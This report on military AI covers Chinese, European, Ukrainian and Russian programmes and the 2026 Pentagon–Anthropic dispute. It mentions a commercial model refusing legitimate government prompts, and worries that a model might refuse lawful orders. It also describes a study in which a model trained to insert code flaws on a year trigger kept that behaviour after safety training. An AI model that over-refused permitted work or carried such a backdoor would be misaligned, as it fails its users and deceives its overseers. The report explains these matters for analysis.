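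Corruption has reached the officers in charge of the reforms. After the Communist Party's leaders proposed the new Five-Year Plan in October 2025, General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, used the party's main newspaper to call for stricter procurement and less corruption. A year later the party confirmed that it had expelled him and 15 other military figures, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). Mann's *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) reported that only two of the commission's seven seats are now filled. Acting or unconfirmed officers also appeared to hold many other senior posts in August, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

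The investigations have extended well beyond the top leadership. In August the PLA asked the public for tips about procurement violations in the Rocket Force, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks public tips on procurement violations in elite Rocket Force* (2026). China Daily's *Senior official calls for tougher oversight to root out corruption* (2026) reports that in November Zhang Shengmin, now a vice-chairman of the commission, called for closer oversight of major equipment research.

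The purges' effect on AI projects is less clear. Liao and Arostegui argue that loyalty campaigns discourage the risk-taking that innovation needs. An officer who fears an investigation has a reason to buy from a familiar state supplier instead of an unknown startup. Tang thinks the purges may help, because they show officials what happens to people who obstruct reform. The first wave, in 2023 and 2024, removed senior generals from the Equipment Development Department and the Rocket Force, yet the number of public AI contracts rose in those years, which suggests that small purchases can continue while senior leaders are being removed. However, both CSET datasets end in December 2024, so they cannot show the effect of the much larger purges since then.

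The PLA also lacks combat experience, having fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. American commanders found out in Iran which planning tools they needed, and Ukrainian drone makers get reports from the front within days. Chinese developers have to rely on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. Several of the contracts in CSET's data are for drone simulators, and one request was for software to translate Ukrainian documents quickly. Simulations are useful for training, but they can only include enemy tactics their designers thought of. The PLA's lack of combat experience is a reason to doubt that it knows which suppliers' products would work in a war, but it does not show that fusion has failed to bring in suppliers.

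### Doubts within the PLA

The PLA's newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders, but the PLA may no longer be able to keep that promise, according to Lim (2026) in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. The promise is hard to reconcile with the PLA's hope that AI will make up for weak officers, because an officer who lacks the judgement to plan an attack may also be unable to tell when the software has planned a bad one.

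Other Chinese writers worry about the technology itself. Sam Bresnick, who worked on both CSET studies, had earlier reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts on AI and war for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts were concerned about poor military data, networks an enemy could penetrate, and AI systems commanders would not trust. Probasco and colleagues also note that Chinese scholars often discuss the difficulty of securing military networks.

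Some of these writers may stress problems to win funding for solving them, but their doubts deserve weight because they go against the confident official line and come from people closer to the systems than any foreign analyst. They also concern problems that a wider choice of suppliers would not fix. A startup can sell the PLA a better algorithm for recognising ships, but it cannot supply years of combat recordings, because the PLA has not fought the battles that would produce them.

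## Europe, Ukraine, Russia and other states

Ukraine has years of combat recordings of the kind the PLA lacks, but little money to make use of them. The European Union has plenty of money, but its main research programme could support only civilian work until December 2025. Russia also has combat recordings, as well as a large defence industry, but it has too few advanced chips and engineers. None of them can match American or Chinese spending on AI.

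### The European Union opens research money to defence

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, had an initial budget of about €95 billion. Article 7(1) of its founding law requires projects to focus exclusively on civilian uses. The rule applies to a project's purpose, not to later uses of its results. A company could take a grant to develop software that guides a crop-survey drone without satellite signals and later sell the software to an army, but it could not propose the military version in its application.

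In December 2025, the EU made two exceptions to Horizon Europe's civilian-only rule with a *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known in Brussels as the defence mini-omnibus. Both apply only to the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that backs young companies. The EIC's ordinary grants and investments may now go to products with possible military uses, as long as the project also advances a civilian use. Its scheme for growing companies may invest in critical defence technology outright.

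The Commission proposed the change in April 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 5 November, according to Science|Business' *Explained EU dual use and defence funding changes*. Companies could not benefit until the Commission amended the EIC's work programme on 17 June 2026, fourteen months after the proposal.

The European Innovation Council's first defence scheme offers €100 million in equity, in stakes of €10 million to €30 million, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. That is enough for three to ten companies and is about 7 per cent of the council's 2026 programme, which Eunews puts at up to €1.4 billion. Firms with dual-use products, including AI, can also apply for grants of up to €2.5 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs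 defence, dual-use tech development*.

To receive defence equity, a company must be established in the EU, Ukraine, Norway or Iceland. A company controlled by owners from elsewhere qualifies only if its host government approves guarantees that the support will not harm European security. Firms established in Ukraine cannot use this exception, so a Ukrainian drone maker under American control is ineligible. British start-ups are also ineligible, although Britain takes part in Horizon Europe's civilian research.

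The European Defence Fund has paid for purely military research and development since 2021, with an initial budget of nearly €8 billion over seven years. It normally requires partners from at least three countries, which spreads know-how across borders but takes time to arrange. It does not fund lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control. According to a 2025 EU regulation, existing EU programmes, including this fund, lack the "scale, flexibility or speed" that defence start-ups need. The regulation opened the fund to Ukrainian companies and allowed governments to transfer some of their regional development money into it.

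Speed is also the reason for AGILE, a €115 million programme for small firms with new defence products. The member states gave it final approval on 12 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026).

The European Investment Bank, which the member states own, can lend far more than these programmes can grant. For years it financed dual-use companies only if they expected more than half their revenue to come from civilian customers. It dropped that test in May 2024 and began to accept purely military projects in March 2025. Three months later it tripled the credit it offers smaller defence suppliers through commercial banks, to €3 billion. It continued to exclude weapons and ammunition, so it could finance a company that makes navigation software but not one that makes attack drones.

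### The next research programme

The EU is still negotiating the 2028–2034 successor to Horizon Europe, and the member states agreed on most of their position in June 2026. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) would make the programme "dual-use by design". Some calls for proposals would be limited to dual-use technologies, and projects with military uses could also compete in the open calls. The European Innovation Council (EIC) would continue to support defence start-ups.

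The European University Association, in its analysis of the member states' text (EUA (2026)), argues that dual-use research should stay within a few clearly labelled calls, because spreading it more widely puts the whole programme's civilian character at risk. It also opposes the defence-only projects in the EIC, although the member states have capped their funding.

EUA's concern about legal certainty is reasonable. Military uses bring limits on which countries and companies may take part, so a laboratory with foreign partners needs to know in advance whether those limits apply. However, civilian and military uses of AI are hard to separate, because the same software can track a cyclist in traffic or a soldier in a forest, regardless of which funding call paid for it.

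The old rule also let foreign governments tell roughly which European research was civilian by looking at who funded it, a benefit that neither side stresses. This signal was imperfect, since armies could use the results anyway, but dual-use by design would remove it. In security dilemma terms, the EU is making its civilian AI research harder to distinguish from military research.

The amounts, like the rules, are uncertain. The Commission proposed €175 billion for the research programme, and the Parliament's industry committee voted on 10 November for €200 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Less than two weeks later, António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, circulated a compromise that would cut the Commission's proposal for the whole EU budget by 10 per cent, according to The New Union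 Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026).

Much of the new defence money would come from a separate European Competitiveness Fund. The same committee wants €264.35 billion for it, compared with the Commission's €234.3 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). The fund would also support clean industry, health and digital technology, so only part of either sum would go to defence.

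| Programme | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EIC defence scheme | €100 million | Open since June 2026 |
| AGILE | €115 million | Adopted in October 2026 |
| European Investment Bank credit for smaller defence suppliers | €3 billion | Announced in June 2025 |
| European Defence Fund, 2021–2027 | Nearly €8 billion at the start | In force, open to Ukrainian firms |
| Next Horizon Europe, 2028–2034 | €175 billion proposed | Under negotiation |
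| European Competitiveness Fund, 2028–2034 | €234.3 billion proposed | Under negotiation |

National governments still do nearly all the defence buying in the EU. The EU's 2027 budget has about €3.1 billion for security and defence out of €199.7 billion, according to Fox and Lion's *EU agrees 2027 budget with €3.1 billion for defence* (2026). Member states together spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, more than 120 times that amount. The EU can help a start-up survive until its first large order, but that order has to come from a national ministry.

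### NATO, Britain and Helsing

NATO's accelerator, DIANA, selects start-ups by competition. It gives each one €100,000, mentors and access to test centres, and the best can get up to €300,000 more. It chose 44 companies for its first round and 150 for 2026. The grants are too small to pay for much development, so the main attraction is probably the introduction to military buyers in 32 countries. But DIANA has no authority to place large orders, and its graduates face the same gap between prototype and large contract as American start-ups.

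The NATO Innovation Fund has €1 billion from 24 of the alliance's members to invest over 15 years. The United States, Canada and France did not join. Its first investments, in 2024, included Fractile, a British designer of chips for running AI models, and ARX Robotics, a German maker of unmanned ground vehicles. The fund's average of about €67 million a year is too little to finance a frontier model, but it can help young hardware companies that ordinary venture investors avoid.

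Britain merged several innovation offices into UK Defence Innovation in July 2025 and gave it £400 million for its first year. Britain also promised to spend at least 10 per cent of its defence equipment budget on new technologies. This promise could matter more than the new office, because it means orders and not just prototypes. But it is easy to meet on paper, since the Ministry of Defence decides what counts as new.

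Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, shows that a European start-up can grow large mostly on private money. It began with software for existing weapons, such as a system to help German Eurofighter jets recognise enemy radars, and later started to build drones. In February 2025 it announced an order of 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. In June 2025 it raised €600 million, six times the size of the EIC's defence scheme, in a round led by the investment firm of Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek.

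Torsten Reil, one of Helsing's founders, argues that Europe should control its own systems so that it can decide how much autonomy to accept. This is a reasonable argument for a European supplier, though it also serves Helsing's interest in winning European orders. A large funding round shows that investors expect governments to buy, but neither it nor Reil's argument shows that the products are good. Press reports in 2025 included complaints about the price and software of an earlier Helsing drone, the HF-1, from people who had dealt with it.

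### Ukraine's short route to the front

The Ukrainian government set up Brave1 in April 2023 as a single office for developers of military technology. It gives them grants, has officers review their ideas, arranges tests and introduces them to combat units. The government also simplified the approval of new drones and let their makers earn up to 25 per cent profit on state contracts. These incentives resemble American ones, but Ukrainian developers can get feedback from the battlefield in days.

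Since 2025, Ukrainian combat units have been able to order from Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of drones and other equipment. They pay partly with points, which they earn for strikes they can prove on video. Officials change the point values to steer the units. In 2025, for example, they raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12. A maker whose drones keep missing soon loses orders, even if they meet every official specification.

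The points measure a drone's value better than the user counts the Pentagon considers when funding AI, but they have the faults of other bonus schemes. Units have a reason to prefer targets that look good on camera, or to hit a vehicle someone else has already disabled. Work that prevents losses, such as jamming, is harder to film.

Foreign companies can also test their products at the front. Under a Brave1 scheme that opened in July 2025, a company sends its product and trains Ukrainian soldiers online, and the soldiers test it and report the results. Ukrainian AI and drone systems routinely outperform Western ones, according to several reports cited in Bego's paper for Chatham House. The paper also notes that Gulf states and the US military have called in Ukrainian specialists to help defend against Iranian drones. These calls for help are better evidence of Ukrainian capability than the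 comparisons, because Ukraine's developers benefit from claims that their products perform better.

Combat footage improves drone software through a repeated cycle. Crews record their flights, and analysts mark the vehicles, soldiers and other objects in the video. Developers train a model on most of the marked images and test it on the rest to check whether it recognises objects it has not seen. They load the new version onto drones, and the next flights show where it fails. If it mistakes a burnt-out tank for a working one, for example, developers add more pictures of wrecks to the training data.

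By late 2024 one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected about two million hours of drone video. Even so, the recordings frequently lack the part most needed to train guidance software, because an attack drone destroys its own camera and the radio link often fails in the final seconds. The footage also becomes less useful as conditions change. A model trained on summer pictures may do badly in snow, or after crews have welded metal cages onto their tanks.

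Ukraine opened a secure data room for developers in January 2026, initially to help them train software that detects and intercepts attack drones. Palantir supplied the platform, so Ukraine relies partly on an American company to use its military data, which is some of the most valuable in the world. Many Ukrainian drones also contain Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and Ukrainian troops communicate through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX.

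### What the drones can do by themselves

Software has taken over separate parts of an attack, and some are much further along than others.

- **Navigation:** Drones on both sides can fly without satellite signals. One method is to compare the ground below with stored images.
- **Final approach:** Software like The Fourth Law's is in regular use. It does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person still picks the target.
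- **Coordination:** The Ukrainian company Swarmer's software lets a few drones decide among themselves which one strikes and when. By September 2025 Ukrainian units had used it in combat more than 100 times, usually with three drones.
- **Target selection:** In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described one of the Russian designs that can attack with no operator, the V2U. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many strikes such drones make.

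Automated guidance in the final approach has spread because it is cheap. In a hypothetical case, a $500 drone that a pilot steers all the way hits its target one time in five, so each hit costs $2,500. If a $100 module raises that to three times in five, each hit costs $1,000. Even a much smaller improvement would pay for the module.

Letting the drone choose its target is harder to justify. The Russian and Ukrainian armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that misidentifies a target could kill soldiers on its own side. Having an operator pick the target removes most of that risk and has little downside while the radio link works. Letting the drone choose becomes easier to justify when jamming cuts the link early or when there are too few operators for the number of drones.

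There is no good public evidence that either side routinely uses large swarms that divide targets among themselves, or that AI directs whole battles. Zelenskyy's warning about AI taking the lead in combat decisions also implies that people still made most of those decisions at the time.

### Russia

Russia has a formal AI programme, but its war effort relies mostly on other arrangements. The national AI strategy, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, deals largely with the civilian economy, and the state-controlled bank Sberbank plays a leading role in it. The defence ministry created a department for AI weapons in 2022. In 2024 it set up Rubicon, a centre that develops drone tactics, trains crews and sends its own units into combat. A separate branch for unmanned forces followed in 2025.

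Russian volunteers supplied much of what the official system failed to deliver early in the war. Groups of engineers and war supporters raised money, assembled small drones in workshops and took them to units they knew. One group in Novgorod developed a drone that trails a thin fibre-optic cable, which Russian troops used widely in the fighting over Kursk in 2024. Jamming cannot cut the link, so the drone can finish its attack without AI. The cable is cheap, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

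Ukraine brought its volunteers into a common market, while Russian volunteers have depended more on personal contacts and officials' goodwill, which makes it harder for a good design from one unit to reach the rest. Russia's advantage comes later, when the state picks a design and its factories produce it in large numbers. For example, Russia first bought the Shahed attack drone from Iran and now mass-produces its own version in Tatarstan. Kempkey and colleagues say Russia, China, Iran and North Korea already exchange military know-how.

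Shortages of chips and talent limit what Russia can do with AI, but chip restrictions hold back its large models more than its drones. Russia cannot make advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer that produced its best processor designs stopped doing so in 2022. Yet Ukrainian intelligence found a small computer module from the American company Nvidia in the V2U drone. A smuggler can hide thousands of these modules in ordinary electronics shipments. The tens of thousands of large chips needed to train a frontier model, and the data centre to run them, are much harder to obtain unnoticed.

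Russia's digital minister said in 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Some have since returned, and the government exempts many IT workers from mobilisation. These exemptions keep people in the country but do not make them want to work on weapons. Russian developers can download open Chinese models instead of training their own, but this leaves them dependent on another country's work.

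### Israel, South Korea, India, Japan and Turkey

Israel recruits technical talent through conscription. The army tests school-leavers and sends some of the strongest to intelligence units such as Unit 8200, where they work on large software projects in their late teens. Many later start companies with people they served with, and the armed forces are an obvious first customer. According to Chatham House, Israel has by some measures the world's seventh-largest AI industry, although it ranks 29th by economic output and 97th by population. Military service is probably part of the explanation, but Israel also has strong universities and decades of American investment, so conscription alone might not produce the same result elsewhere.

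South Korea relies on large conglomerates such as Hanwha and Hyundai to turn government-funded research into weapons at scale, following requirements the government sets. Because the country is still formally at war with North Korea, the conglomerates have a reliable customer at home, and exports have given them a second reason to invest. South Korea also urgently needs automation. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 troops in 2025, because so few young men are reaching military age. The system is good at producing tanks, howitzers and memory chips, but it may be less good at finding small software companies with unusual ideas, since those companies have to reach the army through the conglomerates.

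India's iDEX programme, which began in 2018, sets military problems and gives grants to start-ups that propose solutions. The government expanded the programme in 2025 and launched a dedicated technology fund, after fighting with Pakistan in which, observers thought, some of India's advanced equipment performed poorly. India also wants to import fewer weapons from Russia and the United States.

Japanese universities largely avoided military research after the Second World War. In 2026 the government made it a priority to steer public research money towards dual-use work, partly through the defence ministry's procurement agency. It also subsidises domestic cloud services and AI companies so that Japan depends less on foreign ones.

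Turkey built its position on exports of armed drones, above all the Bayraktar TB2, and uses them to form wider partnerships. Its place in European programmes is disputed. Turkey is one of the 24 investors in the NATO Innovation Fund, but the European Parliament's defence committee voted by 29 to 5 in March to keep it out of the defence parts of the next Horizon Europe, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cypriot MEP proposal to exclude Turkey from defence programme approved* (2026). Baykar, which makes the TB2, bought the Italian aircraft company Piaggio Aerospace in 2025, so Europe's rules on foreign control may affect the company as much as any vote on Turkey's participation.

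### Could defence spending make AI less concentrated?

Bego argues that this activity could help loosen the United States' and China's hold on AI. Military orders would give local firms their first customers and attract engineers and investors, and the resulting skills and products would then spread to civilian companies. Governments that distrust Washington or Beijing would also pay what she calls a "sovereignty premium", accepting a more expensive or less advanced product from a supplier they trust. If investors lost faith in expensive frontier models, cheaper open models would give smaller countries another opportunity. She describes these conclusions as speculative.

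Some evidence supports each step. Five new funds for defence technology opened in Europe in 2025, bringing the total to 13. Orders for the European satellite network OneWeb grew after the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, even though Starlink is the more mature system. Moretti and colleagues' finding that public research money tends to attract private research also supports the idea of a spillover within a country. But the finding does not show that a country catches up with others, because American and Chinese defence research can have the same effect at home.

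Chatham House estimates that investment in defence technology in the United States is about three times the total for the European members of NATO. If Europe's investment grew by 80 per cent a year and America's by 30 per cent, Europe would catch up in three to four years. If Europe's grew by only 40 per cent a year, it would take about 15 years. The 80 per cent rate is hypothetical, though it matches an estimate of one year's growth in venture investment in dual-use AI in the EU, a narrower category. European companies still struggle to raise the large late-stage sums they need to expand.

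Bego's main precedent is Silicon Valley, where early government orders for integrated circuits were large enough to shape the whole industry. Europe's armed forces are too small a customer to have that effect on AI. If EU governments spent 2 per cent of their defence budgets on AI, the total would be about €7.6 billion a year, less than 3 per cent of what the largest American technology companies spent on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025.

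European governments also split their money across separate national orders. Suppose it costs €2 million to adapt a drone to one army's radios and rules and get it approved. If ten armies each buy 500, this adds €4,000 to the price of every drone. A joint order for 5,000 with a single approval would add only €400. The EU is trying to encourage joint buying, and in September 2026 its member states approved five cross-border defence projects for EU funding (Singsit, 2026, *EU Council approves five joint defence projects for EDIP funding*). But each government still wants factories and jobs at home, and the push for sovereign technology could divide spending further if every country insists on its own national champion.

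Dependence on American suppliers may be the hardest of these problems to fix. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud storage market. The Dutch defence ministry plans its own cloud, and the Austrian army has moved some of its software to a European alternative, but Chatham House warns that some military dependencies could take more than a decade to replace. The EU's planned AI gigafactories, large data centres for training models, would reduce reliance on American cloud providers, but they would still need advanced chips, and nearly all the suitable ones are American designs. A supplier could less easily cut off a European data centre than a rented American cloud, but the US government could still block future chip shipments.

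Bego separates the race to build frontier models from the races to spread AI through the economy and find uses for it, and her argument is much stronger for the last two. Ukraine has shown that a country with no frontier model can lead in drone software, which runs on small, cheap chips and improves with combat data. Defence spending could well produce more countries with specialties like this in Europe and Asia, but it is unlikely to produce a third frontier power, at least at close to present budgets.

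Other countries have some leverage over the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI processors need. American AI companies could not expand without these machines and memory chips. Yet the Netherlands has not decided alone where ASML can sell its machines, because US-led restrictions have kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019.

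## Disputes between governments and AI companies over military use

It is easier for a government to stop a company like ASML from selling to a foreign army than to make a company sell to the country's own army on terms the company dislikes. Armed forces that rely on a commercial AI model need its developer for every new version, and the developer may object to some of their intended uses. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, failed to agree on two such uses. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and two courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

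### How a developer can limit a military customer

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Most customers accept it as written, but a large one can negotiate changes by contract. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon policy allowed Claude to be used for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

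Anthropic has no technical way to enforce that policy. It cannot see the prompts that Pentagon staff give Claude, so it would learn of a breach only if someone told it. It could then end the contract or go to court.

Technical safeguards do not depend on the customer's cooperation, but they can block legitimate work. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they can run separate software that detects harmful activity and intervenes. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a weaker monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

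A developer that runs a model on its own servers can suspend a customer's account. Anthropic cannot do this with Claude on the Pentagon's systems, because it cannot alter or shut down a model after handing it over. The Pentagon gets improvements only by installing a newly trained model, so the developer has leverage at that point. Hegseth's order to install new models within 30 days of release gives developers this leverage more often.

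### From bans on military use to "any lawful use"

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI dropped those words that month but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril on defences against drones.

Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, also forbade military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama without permission, so the ban had mainly restrained users who were willing to obey it.

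In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees protested Project Maven. The removal suggests that a company's own policy is a weak long-term limit, since the company can rewrite it when its business or the politics change.

The Pentagon then tried to remove the remaining limits. In a Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The word "may" makes this instruction broad, because almost any restriction could limit some lawful operation. The law firm Holland & Knight's advice to contractors, *Department of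 War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, warns that these terms could conflict with common commercial safeguards and suggests that some companies may need separate military products.

An "any lawful use" clause rules out illegal uses, but the government's lawyers usually decide what is legal, and courts seldom review military operations. The clause also permits uses the law has not yet addressed. For example, no American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main limits on them are in a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite.

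Hegseth wants the best commercial models quickly and without restrictions. These demands can conflict because the developer of the best model may insist on some restrictions.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Undersecretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. The two men exchanged draft contract language for three months.

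Michael later gave two reasons for distrusting Anthropic that went beyond the wording of the contract. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Having to call for permission is a more serious concern, because a commander under fire cannot wait for a supplier's approval.

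On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to military systems and the second that it is essential to them.

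Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the dispute was over who would make the final decision on military use, not over a use the Pentagon had planned.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

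Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who called Anthropic "hostile" and cited its conduct in the press. On 4 March Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. It filed both cases on 9 March.

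| | San Francisco | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, three judges |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck it down | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The Pentagon had first warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and said Anthropic might supply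 a "poisoned" new version. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

The D.C. Circuit's majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the risk that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At a hearing in May, he had pointed out that the military would soon need a model very different from the one it was using. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the same hearing and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

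The courts disagreed partly because of the wording of the laws, since section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The wording does not explain why they disagreed about retaliation. Lin had good evidence of a motive to punish, including Hegseth's post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and the complaints about the press in the memo. But Katsas's concern does not depend on the developer having bad motives, since even a well-meaning developer could deliver a model that refuses a lawful order.

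The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, which should catch many refusals. Testing is less reliable against deliberate sabotage. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This supports the Pentagon's fear of hidden flaws, but any supplier's model could have them.

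### The ban in practice

In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. They said the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, or as a tool for writing software for a Pentagon system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

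In mid-July the Air Force sent many of the largest military contractors a letter telling them to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Those that did not comply would risk all their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors heard that they could ignore the letter for the time being, according to the New York Times report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

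The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, kept using Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Agency officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

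This continued use weakens the claim that Anthropic's models are too dangerous for national security work, but does not refute it, because an agency of hacking specialists may be able to manage risks that an ordinary weapons contractor cannot.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

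At the start of December, the section 4713 designation still kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts, while Lin's ruling left other federal agencies free to buy it.

### Who should decide?

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but citizens have no vote on a company's usage policy. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander using software from ten companies would have to follow ten lists, some stricter than any law Congress had passed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system, the military can't be sure it can rely on that system.

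Anthropic's case for its restrictions starts from what developers learn in testing about how their models fail. A maker of any other equipment can refuse to sell it for a job it cannot do safely. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

His argument about the law is strongest for surveillance. American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers that they would generally need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Going through such records for millions of people used to take more analysts than any agency had, but AI removes much of that limit without any change in the law. A contract with one supplier is a poor remedy because the government can use another company's model, as Hegseth pointed out, and only Congress can set a rule that covers every company.

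The argument for elected control justifies refusing to buy Claude, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It may also justify keeping Claude out of other companies' military products, where a restriction could cause trouble unnoticed. It does much less to justify telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including nonmilitary work. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, criticizes that approach and objects to officials making flimsy security claims against a business.

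### Deterring suppliers or disciplining them

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract. The company had an incentive to give a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the measures.

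A hypothetical company expects a $20 million profit from a military contract but would lose $1 billion if the Pentagon designated it. If insisting on restrictions brings a 5 per cent chance of designation, the expected loss is $50 million, and the company turns down the contract. If accepting every lawful use cuts the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $10 million, and the company signs. The threat of designation therefore leads companies to give up their restrictions if they are willing to, and to refuse the contract if they are not.

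So far there is more evidence of discipline, at least among the largest developers. In March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees who might object to particular military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a new version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Neither example proves that the punishment changed either company's behaviour, since both had loosened their policies beforehand.

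Deterrence is harder to observe, because a startup that decides against military work seldom announces it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) shows that at least one of these groups was still worried in September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If the Pentagon wants to attract new suppliers with grants and easier contracts, it has a reason not to frighten them away.

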